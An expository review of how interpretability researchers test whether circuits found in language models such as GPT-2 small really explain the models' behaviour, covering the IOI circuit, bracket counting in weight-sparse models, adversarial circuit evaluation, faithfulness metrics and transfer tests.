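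TripleIO separates two explanations that the earlier prompts could not. "Mary" now occurs three times and "John" twice, so a model that picked the less frequent name would answer "John". GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" on average. Nainani and colleagues expected the IOI algorithm to give "John" as well, because they thought it suppressed the most repeated name. In Wang and colleagues' version, the algorithm drops every repeated name, which leaves no answer.

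The circuit does nearly as well on DoubleIO as on the original prompts and slightly better on TripleIO, although the algorithm it supposedly implements can't solve either.

### Why the circuit did better than the model

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the mean ablation of everything outside it. The published circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John", because "John" is the only name that repeats in an ordinary IOI prompt. In a DoubleIO prompt, these heads can also respond at the second "Mary", but the ablation removes that response. Because of the ablation, the S-inhibition heads receive information about only one repeated name, "John", and steer the name movers away from it.

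The researchers call this S2 hacking, after the position of the second "John". It happens only in the ablated circuit, so the circuit gets the right answer for a reason that doesn't exist in the full model. Ordinary IOI prompts can't reveal the problem because they have no second "Mary" for the ablation to hide.

Attention patterns support this explanation. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary" in the circuit. Duplicate token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 shift in the same direction.

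S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model. This may be why the model still usually prefers "Mary" when both names repeat. The model detects both repetitions, but some of the heads that act on them respond more to "John", whereas the three-step algorithm treats both names the same way.

### The new circuits

Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that would explain the model's behaviour on the new prompts. They started with the published circuit, restored edges from other tokens, and measured which ones brought the circuit's performance closest to the model's. For DoubleIO, these were ten edges from the second "Mary" to the duplicate token and previous token heads. TripleIO needed ten more from the third "Mary". Adding edges from the first "Mary" made little difference.

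| | Original IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Edges | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Share of edges from the original circuit | 100% | 92% | 85% |
| New circuit's logit difference | | 1.621 | 0.974 |
| Model's logit difference | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |

They also repeated the path patching search on the new prompts and found that the same heads mattered at each stage. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, reusing all its components.

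This conclusion depends on what counts as a component. Wang and colleagues tie their nodes to token positions, so a duplicate token head acting at the second "Mary" would be a new node. If a component is just a head, the reuse is complete, as we would expect from the verbal description, because heads that detect repeated names should detect any repeated name. The description of the heads therefore held up better than the formal circuit, which specified too narrow a set of positions for them.

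With the extra edges, the circuit's logit difference declines by a similar amount to the model's. Compared with the original prompts, it falls by 48% on DoubleIO and 69% on TripleIO, while the model's falls by 39% and 65%. However, the researchers chose the edges partly because they brought the circuit closest to the model on these prompts, so the match is not an independent prediction.

The order of the names also mattered. On DoubleIO prompts, the model's logit difference averaged about 2.8 when "Mary" came first and 1.2 when "John" did. Nainani and colleagues suggest that previous token head 2.2 is responsible, because it attends about twice as much to whichever name comes first. But according to the published account, previous token heads help the model detect that a name repeats, which leads it to avoid that name. More attention to "Mary" should then make the model less likely to answer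 "Mary", not more. The head may be involved, but its attention alone doesn't explain the effect.

Writing these prompts required no knowledge of attention heads, but researchers needed the circuit to discover that its earlier success was partly due to the ablation and to identify the connections it was missing.

### Acronyms that GPT-2 gets wrong

Some researchers find the failures first, then use the circuit to explain them. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how GPT-2 small completes three-letter acronyms. For example, it should predict "O" after "The Chief Executive Officer (CE".

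They built acronyms from random nouns and patched each attention head with its output on a prompt with a different third word. Heads 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10 had the largest effects. Head 9.9 is also one of the name movers in the IOI circuit. Further experiments suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its first letter. This algorithm should work for any word, so it gives no reason to expect mistakes.

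To find mistakes, the researchers started with prompts the model got right and had a program change the third word. Gradients can't be applied directly to a choice between words, so the program adjusted the word's embedding vector to make an error more likely. At each step, it calculated the gradient at the embedding of the nearest real noun. They collected 1,000 prompts the model got wrong.

The search used the output of the whole model, so it would have found the same prompts if nobody had known about the circuit. Words beginning with A and S were heavily overrepresented. The paper measures this by the relative increase in each letter's share:

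$$\Delta p_i = \frac{p_i^{\text{adversarial}} - p_i^{\text{original}}}{p_i^{\text{original}}}$$

The value was about 6 for A and 3 for S, so A was roughly seven times as common as in the original prompts, and S roughly four times. This shows which letters the search tended to end on, but not how often the model fails on each letter. Since only one word varied, the researchers could have calculated the error rates directly by trying every noun on their list in each prompt.

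The circuit was more useful for explaining the errors. When the third word began with A, all three heads favoured the wrong answer. Head 10.10 contributed the most, pushing the model towards Q, and it also pushed towards Q when the word began with S. Both results contradict the simple claim that the head copies the first letter.

But the researchers only calculated how much each head added to the logits, without intervening on them. They also chose the prompts because the model failed on them, so some heads were bound to favour a wrong answer. Replacing head 10.10's output with its output on a prompt that the model gets right would test whether the head causes the errors. Why the head favours Q is still unexplained.

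### Errors with closing parentheses

A model can also make mistakes even when it contains components that would give the right answer. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied this in seven models that had to close one to four parentheses in a line of Python. After `print(str(str(str(454`, for example, the model should output four closing parentheses, which form a single token in all seven models.

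All the models were nearly perfect with one or two parentheses, but many failed with more.

| Model | Three parentheses | Four parentheses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 83% |

Rai and colleagues calculated how much each head or neuron added to the logits of the four possible tokens, to see which components favoured the right answer. They counted a component as accurate on a version of the task if the right token scored highest at least 70% of the time. Most of the accurate components succeeded on only one version, which is not impressive because a head that always favoured three closing parentheses would get every three-parenthesis prompt right.

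The researchers considered a mechanism sound only if it worked on more than one version. In CodeLlama, head 30.0 was almost perfect on all four versions, better than the full model's average of 96%. The head attended mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis was still open.

The paper argues that the models fail because many unreliable components outweigh a few reliable ones. To test this, the researchers ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying just ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. With up to 60 heads, every model reached about 100% on every version, except GPT-2 small on four parentheses.

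The researchers had used the right answers to choose the heads, so some improvement was to be expected. But they amplified the same heads for every version, and the models still did well with one and two parentheses, so the heads can't just have been making the models add more parentheses. This is strong evidence that the models contain working mechanisms that they underuse. The evidence that the unreliable components cause the errors is weaker, because the researchers did not remove those components to see whether accuracy improved.

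The prompts were also very similar, as only a three-digit number changed within each version. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may make the method look more effective than it is.

The researchers compared their ranking with one based on circuits they had found by activation patching. Amplifying the circuits' heads worked about as well in the models with more than a billion parameters, but not in the smaller ones. In GPT-2 medium, accuracy was about 100% when they amplified the ten most reliable heads, but fell to 4% when they also amplified five circuit heads that act at earlier positions. A head that moves information the model needs can lower accuracy when its output is too large.

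The circuits would not have been a good way to predict the errors either, because Rai and colleagues extracted the circuits using only prompts that the models got right. This is normal for patching, but it can leave out the components responsible for mistakes. Someone who ran such a circuit on a harder prompt might therefore expect the model to succeed where it actually fails. Earlier studies of generated code had already revealed the errors.

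### Counting brackets in a weight-sparse model

The best example of a circuit predicting mistakes comes from a model trained to be easy to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

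For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a target level of performance when everything outside it was mean-ablated. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. They then chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand.

One of these circuits decides whether to close a Python list with "]" or, if the list is inside another list, with "]]". It works in three steps:

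1. The embedding of an open bracket activates a detector.
2. An attention head in layer 2 attends equally to all the tokens so far, so it outputs the detector's average value.
3. A head in layer 4 compares this average with a threshold and promotes "]]" if the average is higher.

If the detector has the value $v$ at each open bracket and zero elsewhere, the average over $n$ tokens with $b$ open brackets is

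$$d = \frac{v\,b}{n}$$

Suppose $v$ is 1 and the threshold is 0.08. A nested list with two open brackets in 16 tokens gives an average of 0.125, so the circuit correctly outputs "]]". A flat list with one open bracket in 16 tokens gives 0.0625, so it correctly outputs "]".

The formula suggests two ways to make the model fail. One is to put an unmatched open bracket in a comment before a flat list. If the comment adds four tokens, the average becomes 2/20 = 0.10, and the circuit wrongly outputs "]]". The other is to make a nested list very long. With two open brackets in 32 tokens, the average falls to 2/32 = 0.0625, and the circuit wrongly outputs "]".

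Gao and colleagues tried both on the full model, without removing anything outside the circuit, and both worked. On long lists, the errors closely followed the activation of the channel that carries the average. Long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability.

Someone testing whether a model can count brackets might well think of putting an extra bracket in a comment. The effect of list length is harder to guess, because length would not affect a program that counted brackets. The circuit also predicts a gradual decline as the list gets longer, which is more specific than predicting that a certain kind of prompt will cause errors. The long lists are therefore better evidence than the repeated names in IOI that studying the circuit taught researchers something new.

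But long inputs can be difficult for other reasons, so the dense models' failures don't show that they also average over brackets. A useful control would be to compare two comments of the same length, one without a bracket and one with an unmatched bracket. According to the formula, the first should push the model towards "]" because it adds tokens but no open brackets, and the second should push it towards "]]". A general difficulty with long inputs would not explain opposite effects.

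*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that these small circuits do not match the model's "true computations". Gao and colleagues also say that the circuits fall short of the standard of causal scrubbing. These doubts matter less for the bracket predictions, because the mistakes occurred in the full model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks at single weights instead of task-specific circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models are individually interpretable, far more than in dense models. If so, researchers might be able to predict failures without first choosing a task and extracting its circuit. Gao and colleagues doubted that this would be practical for bracket counting, since the six main channels in that circuit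 have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so training large models this way is impractical. Gao and colleagues have begun training sparse models to imitate the internal activations of existing dense ones. In an early test, they changed a sparse model's record of whether a string had opened with a single or double quotation mark, then transferred that change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with the other kind of mark.

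## Searching for prompts on which circuit and model disagree

A researcher can also look for a circuit's failures without first predicting where it will fail, by running the circuit and the full model on many ordinary prompts and reading the prompts on which their outputs differ most.

A small average gap between circuit and model can hide prompts on which they disagree strongly. Suppose the gap is 0.1 on 98 prompts out of 100 and 6 on the other two. The average is only 0.22, but the circuit doesn't explain the model's behavior on those two prompts. If both mention a kiss, for example, the circuit may lack components that matter only on prompts that mention one.

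### Comparing outputs prompt by prompt

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this for the published IOI, docstring and greater-than circuits. They resample-ablated every edge outside the circuit, using a corrupted prompt, and measured the gap between the circuit's output and the full model's by KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_t M(t)\,\ln\frac{M(t)}{C(t)}$$

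Here $M(t)$ and $C(t)$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token $t$. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and all other tokens are grouped as one. If the circuit gives "Mary" 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. If the circuit gives "Mary" only 0.01, the divergence is 3.8. Large values therefore come mostly from tokens to which the model gives a high probability and the circuit gives a very low one.

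For each task, the researchers paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, making a million pairs. They reported the maximum divergence and several high percentiles, then read the ten pairs with the highest divergence.

### How many prompts a percentile needs

The 95th percentile of a sample can easily fall below the true one, which would make the circuit look better than it is. To get a safe upper bound, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso take a slightly higher value from the sample. For the $p$-th percentile with a margin $\epsilon$, they sort the $n$ divergences and take the one at position $k = \lceil (p+\epsilon)\,n \rceil$, counting from the smallest. The probability that this value is at or above the true percentile is

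$$\Pr(\text{bound holds}) = F_{\text{Binom}}(k-1;\; n,\, p)$$

where $F_{\text{Binom}}(k-1; n, p)$ is the probability of at most $k-1$ successes in $n$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $p$. The formula works because each sample has a probability $p$ of falling below the true percentile, and the bound fails only if at least $k$ of them do.

With $p = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, 1,282 independent samples are enough for 95% confidence. The bound is then the 1,231st smallest divergence, or the 52nd largest. It is too low only if at least 1,231 samples fall below the true 95th percentile. On average, about 1,218 do, with a standard deviation of about 8, so the chance of this is about 5%.

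A researcher who can accept a margin of 0.04 needs only 59 samples, and the bound is the largest divergence among them. The method works for any distribution of divergences, but it covers only prompts like those sampled and does not bound the worst case.

Pairing each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts gives a million pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each prompt appears in 1,000 of them. One unusual clean prompt could account for all of the 100 worst pairs. The researchers suggest counting the million pairs as 1,000 independent samples, which they consider an underestimate. That sample count gives 92% confidence in a bound on the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.01.

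### The worst pairs for three circuits

Earlier tests of these circuits matched each clean prompt with a similar corrupted one. In IOI, for example, the two prompts had the same place and object and differed only in the names. For their main results, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso instead paired any clean prompt with any corrupted prompt for the same task. They also sampled a million pairs matched in the original way.

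| Circuit | Free mixing: mean | 95th percentile | Maximum | Original matching: mean | 95th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 7.99 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 1.65 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 6.66 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 3.29 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 3.77 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

In IOI, six of the ten worst freely mixed pairs involve a romantic object, either a kiss or a necklace, though the dataset has eight objects in total. When the researchers grouped all the pairs by object, the pairs with these two had especially bad results at the highest percentiles. The researchers suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts and become active when the object is romantic. This is only a guess, and the other four of the ten worst pairs, including the worst one, involve a basketball. The ten pairs also contain only six different clean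 prompts, and five of the pairs share one corrupted prompt.

Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs share a corrupted prompt, which contains a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit predicts "file", which isn't in the clean prompt. Components outside the circuit must therefore strongly influence which parameter the model predicts. The researchers found no confirmed explanation for why some docstring prompts do much worse than others.

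The greater-than circuit did best. In all ten of its worst cases, its top answer was the same as the model's. The failures occurred because the corrupted prompts push the circuit towards a very different distribution. After "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", only the numbers from 95 to 99 are correct, but the corrupted prompts end their first year in 01, which allows nearly any number.

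### Whether to mix the prompts freely

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend free mixing on the grounds that the published explanation of IOI doesn't depend on the place or object. Changing them should therefore do no harm. This is a fair test of the claim that the circuit contains everything that matters. But it is a harder test than the circuit's discoverers set, and some of the failures may have little to do with choosing between two names. In eight of the ten worst IOI pairs, the circuit's top answer was "them". That is a natural way to continue a corrupted prompt in which a third person gives something after two others went somewhere. The circuit has failed to predict a name at all, which the usual logit difference would not measure.

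The largest divergences from free mixing also seem inconsistent with the outputs listed beside them. In two of the ten worst IOI pairs, the circuit's top answer is the right name. In one greater-than pair with a divergence of 5.18, the circuit gives "95" a logit of 27.45 and the model gives it 27.43, and their other top answers are also close. Outputs this similar would normally have a divergence well below 1, so the exact values for free mixing may be unreliable.

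The original matching gives better evidence that an average can hide failures, because the IOI circuit's average is already poor with free mixing. With the original matching, the average is only 0.59, but the worst pair is more than 15 standard deviations above it. The ten worst pairs listed are all ordinary sentences that the model completes correctly and the circuit completes with the repeated name. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model answers "Stephen", while the circuit's logit for "Jacob" is at least 6.5 higher than for any other token. Seven of the ten involve a kiss or a necklace, so that pattern doesn't depend on free mixing.

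### Extreme scores caused by division

A terrible score on one prompt doesn't always mean that the circuit is far from the model. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the extreme scores for single prompts in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* are largely harmless. They study unfaithfulness, defined as

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_C}{Q_M}\right|$$

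where $Q_M$ is how much the model's score changes between the corrupted prompt and the clean one, and $Q_C$ is the same change for the circuit. If the model barely distinguishes the two prompts, $Q_M$ is close to zero and even a small gap produces an enormous ratio. The following numbers are made up to show the effect.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of edges in the circuit ($Q_C$) | 3.60 | 0.32 |
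| Contribution of omitted edges | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Full model's change ($Q_M$) | 4.00 | 0.02 |
| Gap between circuit and model | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Unfaithfulness ($U$) | 0.1 | 15 |

The circuit is slightly closer to the model on prompt B, but its unfaithfulness there is 150 times as high.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Prompts with a small $Q_M$ tended to have high unfaithfulness, even though the actual gap between circuit and model was usually smaller. They attribute this to "selective contribution scaling". When the model's response to a prompt is weaker, the contributions of the most important edges shrink a lot, while those of the many minor edges change little. The omitted edges then make up a larger share of the total, as on prompt B.

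This happened even when the researchers extracted a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over prompts that need different circuits doesn't fully explain it. On one prompt about subject-verb agreement, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, but some larger circuits reached about 80. The small circuit may have matched the model by coincidence. To reduce this noise, the researchers also report the worst score among all tested circuits of at least a given size.

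The same problem can affect a whole set of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measured how much two estimates of one circuit's faithfulness could differ solely because of which 200 prompts were in the test set. The median difference was 5.6 percentage points. For one task variant in a Qwen model, the difference was about 122 points, because the full model scored almost the same as an empty circuit, which made the denominator of the faithfulness score close to zero.

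This explanation doesn't apply to the results of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso. They used KL divergence, which doesn't divide by the size of the model's preference, so a weak preference can't inflate it in this way. Wu and colleagues found a different numerical problem with KL divergence: it could become infinite in Pythia-160M because the computer rounded some tokens' probabilities to exactly zero. But rounding cannot explain why the IOI circuit outputs "Jacob" when the model outputs "Stephen".

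When the model's preference between names is weak, a circuit can be numerically close to the model and still rank a different name first. This is especially important for the model's mistakes, which often occur when its preference is weak.

### The prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. They ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI prompts and found 884 where the model scored the repeated name above the right one. To test the published circuit, they mean-ablated the attention heads outside it and left the MLP blocks running. The circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. The circuit's overall faithfulness was still 0.956, because errors are less than 1% of the prompts and hardly affect the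 average.

Weak preferences explain little of this difference. The circuit matched 14.8% of the errors but 94.9% of correct answers on which the model's preference was similarly weak. Three automatically extracted circuits also did much worse on errors, matching between 11.4% and 41.7% of them. But one automatically extracted docstring circuit did slightly better on errors, matching 69.4% of them and 65.6% of the model's correct answers.

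The researchers then searched for heads that could make the circuit reproduce the IOI errors it was missing. Adding 63 combinations of head and token position to the published circuit raised its agreement with the model on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on 26,000 new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Similar random additions raised agreement on errors to at most 41.3%, and shifting the circuit's output towards the repeated name raised it to 20.4%. The chosen heads therefore carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

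Some of that information comes from the object. Zhang and colleagues took the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced and replaced what the added heads read at the object's position with what they would have read from "snack". This restored the right name on 107 prompts. When the researchers held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore affects how strongly the model avoids the repeated name, although the published explanation gives it no role.

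This supports the idea that components outside the circuit respond to the object, but not that romance is what matters. The experiment didn't compare romantic objects with others. It also used prompts that the model gets wrong, whereas the model was right in the worst IOI pairs.

A smaller audit found an even larger effect of the object. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts with a different list of eight objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gives "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255.

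The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the first word the model generated was the right name, so these failures may not be confusions between the two names. If the model continued "gave the keys to" with "the", that would count as a failure even if it scored "Mary" far above "John". This scoring rule could also explain why their error rate was 20%, compared with less than 1% in the larger study. They did not run the circuit, so the audit can't show whether the circuit would have made the same errors.

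The audit also shows how easily a feature can be mistaken for the cause of a failure. Among 24,576 sparse autoencoder features, the one that best separated failures from successes (Cohen's $d$ = 2.93) had the label "cryptographic keys". When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed this feature's contribution, the model got two of the 45 "keys" prompts right instead of three. This is evidence against the explanation the label suggests, that the model was confusing door keys with encryption keys. They also generated new sets of prompts with other random seeds. Across five sets, the failure rate on "keys" prompts stayed between 75% and 93%, but this feature ranked first in only one.

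## Checking whether a circuit holds for other wordings of the task

The IOI circuit can fail on a sentence that differs from others only in the object someone gives, and rewording the sentence is a bigger change. GPT-2 small might use one mechanism to find the right name in an active sentence and another in a passive sentence or one that mentions a third person. A circuit that researchers found using one wording would then explain only part of the task, however faithful it was on prompts with that wording.

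### The transfer test

Researchers can check for this with a transfer test, which has four steps:

1. Write variants of the task that keep the rule for the right answer but change the syntax, the difficulty or the subject matter.
2. Extract a circuit from each variant separately.
3. Measure the faithfulness of every circuit on new prompts from every variant.
4. On each variant, compare the other circuits' scores with the score of that variant's own circuit.

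If $f(C, D)$ is the faithfulness of circuit $C$ on prompts $D$, the shortfall of variant $i$'s circuit on variant $j$ is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

Suppose a circuit found using active sentences scores 0.90 on active sentences and 0.60 on passive ones, while a circuit found using passive sentences scores 0.70 on passive ones. The first circuit then falls 0.10 short of the second on passive sentences. Its drop from 0.90 to 0.60 overstates how poorly it transfers, because even the circuit found using passive sentences scores only 0.70 on them.

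A circuit's score also depends on which prompts are in the test set, so a small shortfall may be due to chance. To estimate this variation by bootstrapping, a researcher with a test set of 200 prompts draws 200 from it at random with replacement, recalculates the faithfulness, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results is the noise floor, and only a shortfall larger than that counts as a failure to transfer.

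Daking Rai, Mor Geva and Ziyu Yao ran this test in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They used GPT-2 small, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The tasks were IOI, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which a model is given "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must output what box D contains. They wrote 32 variants of these tasks. For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of the model's edges as the circuit. They then compared variants that differed in the same respect.

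| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding makes up three quarters of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. Four of them come from IOI, with at least one in each model. Circuits for repeated sequences always transferred, so changing a prompt's surface form doesn't always change the circuit a model needs.

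One-way transfer is harder to interpret. The mechanism for one variant might include everything the other needs, or the two might be different mechanisms that share some parts. The count also treats large and small failures alike, as long as they exceed the noise floor.

The noise floor accounts for random variation in which prompts were used to test the circuit, but not in which prompts were used to extract it. If the researchers had extracted a circuit from another 600 prompts of the same variant, they might have found different edges, which could explain some of the smaller shortfalls.

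### One circuit with two mechanisms

Extracting a single circuit from a mixture of wordings doesn't solve the problem, because that circuit can score well on every wording even if the model uses a different mechanism for each. Rai, Geva and Yao showed this by mixing addition and entity binding, two tasks that the model clearly handles differently. In the Llama model, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity binding circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. Yet a single circuit extracted from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.60 for the entity binding circuit.

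The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the other two. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. This model's graph has about a million edges, so a circuit with 5% of them has room for two mechanisms. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's two high scores could easily conclude that the model does both tasks in the same way.

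To avoid such mixtures, the researchers propose sorting the prompts into groups and then extracting a circuit from each group. They calculate an EAP-IG score for every edge on each prompt, then record only which edges make up the top 99% of the total score. They compress these lists to 20 numbers per prompt and group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm.

This method separates prompts from different tasks well. In GPT-2 small, it sorted a mixture of IOI prompts and repeated sequences into seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. Circuits found on the repeated-sequence groups had a faithfulness near zero on almost all IOI prompts. Circuits found on random groups of the same prompts worked on both tasks.

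Within a task, the results were less clear. For the seven pairs of variants that failed in both directions, 87% to 100% of the prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant. Four of the seven pairs also produced circuits that clearly covered different variants, compared with two under random grouping. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also had to fix the number of groups in advance, because choosing it automatically split each task into too many groups. The method can suggest where mechanisms might differ, but researchers still need to check its suggestions with a transfer test.

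### Comparing circuits by their edges

Many studies compare circuits by counting the edges they have in common instead of running a transfer test. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have a Jaccard index of 50/150 = 0.33, although half of each circuit is in the other. The index is even lower, 0.25, for a circuit of 50 edges and one of 200 that contains all of it. Unrelated circuits also overlap by chance, and this overlap grows with circuit size.

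Overlap predicted transfer only weakly in the tests by Rai, Geva and Yao. The median overlap index was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for those that transferred in one, and 0.54 for those that transferred in both.

Wu and colleagues found a much sharper division in subject-verb agreement. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts to GPT-2 small and compared the circuits by template. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but sharing almost no edges between groups. Circuits also varied with the template in IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that researchers can find a complete circuit for any task.

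However, the agreement templates differ in more than wording. After "The pilot from the cities", the verb depends on the first noun, so the model has to carry that noun's number to the end of the prompt. After "The pilots that the guard", the verb depends on the last word, so no attention head has to move the number from an earlier position. Circuits for these prompts would need different edges even if the model used the same rule to choose the verb. This could explain part of the split.

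Beyond overlap, Wu and colleagues report a case in which they patched the circuit from one prompt into the model on another prompt to make a plural verb more likely, but a singular verb became more likely instead. This is only one case, but such failures matter to anyone who wants to use a circuit to control a model.

One hope was that weight-sparse models, which have few connections, would use one circuit for all templates of a task. In the models that Gao and colleagues trained, circuits for different templates did overlap more as the weights became sparser. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, so the increase may mean only that a smaller network has to reuse more of its parts.

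### How much circuits vary by chance

Two extractions from the same kind of prompt can also produce different circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced this variation to the scores of individual edges. They measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on a set of IOI prompts. An edge's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP, a faster gradient-based method, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

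Méloux and colleagues then repeated the extraction on resampled data, using GPT-2 small and two Llama models. Resampling the same prompts with repeats gave circuits with an average Jaccard index of 0.56, and paraphrasing the prompts gave an average of 0.80. They didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts, where Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between the circuits for different templates, so the two results need not contradict each other. The two averages also cover different tasks, so they can't show that paraphrasing changes a circuit less than resampling does.

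Some of the circuits reproduced the model's behavior poorly. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, different settings of the extraction method gave IOI circuits of 3 to 12 edges, whose answers differed from the model's on 69% to 82% of prompts. Overlap is also very sensitive to small differences between circuits of this size. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an index of only 5/7, or 0.71. Instability in such circuits is therefore weak evidence about whether a faithful circuit would be stable. The recommendation to report the average overlap between repeated extractions is still good, because a reader can't interpret an overlap of 0.5 between wordings without knowing how much circuits extracted from the same wording overlap.

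Part of the variation comes from the scoring formula, and Wu and colleagues propose a correction. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at each step between the corrupted and clean prompts. The corrected version, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the edge's activation changes over that step:

$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^{K} - a^{0}}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^{k} \qquad\quad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^{k}\,\bigl(a^{k+1} - a^{k}\bigr)$$

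Here $a^k$ is the activation and $g^k$ the gradient at step $k$. Suppose there are two steps. In the first, the gradient is 1 and the activation stays at 0; in the second, the gradient is 0 and the activation rises to 4. The activation changes only when it has no influence, so it contributes nothing. CEAP gives it a score of 0, but EAP-IG gives it 2. When Wu and colleagues extracted circuits from four samples of 1,000 prompts each, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

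The cutoff that decides which edges belong to a circuit is another source of instability, since a tiny change in an edge's score can move it across the cutoff. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids the cutoff by ranking all the edges and correlating the rankings from two versions of a task. Sun divided addition into 64 versions by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and compared their rankings in Gemma 2 2B. Linking versions whose rankings correlated at 0.6 or higher gave roughly five families. For example, sums with a longer first number were in a different family from sums with a longer second number.

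The number of families depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 versions formed one family, and most of the separate families appeared at thresholds between 0.58 and 0.79. Sun also found that the model was more accurate when the first number was longer, sometimes by more than 20%, so it doesn't treat 1,234 + 5 and 5 + 1,234 alike. Both results are consistent with the model using different procedures, but neither tests whether the components important for one kind of sum would be enough for the other.

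### Tracing a single prompt

Researchers can avoid averaging over wordings by tracing a circuit for one prompt. Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez do this by combining EAP-IG scores from paraphrases of a single question. ACC++, a method by Franco and colleagues, uses one ordinary run of the model and the weights that determine where each head attends, so it needs no paraphrases or corrupted prompt.

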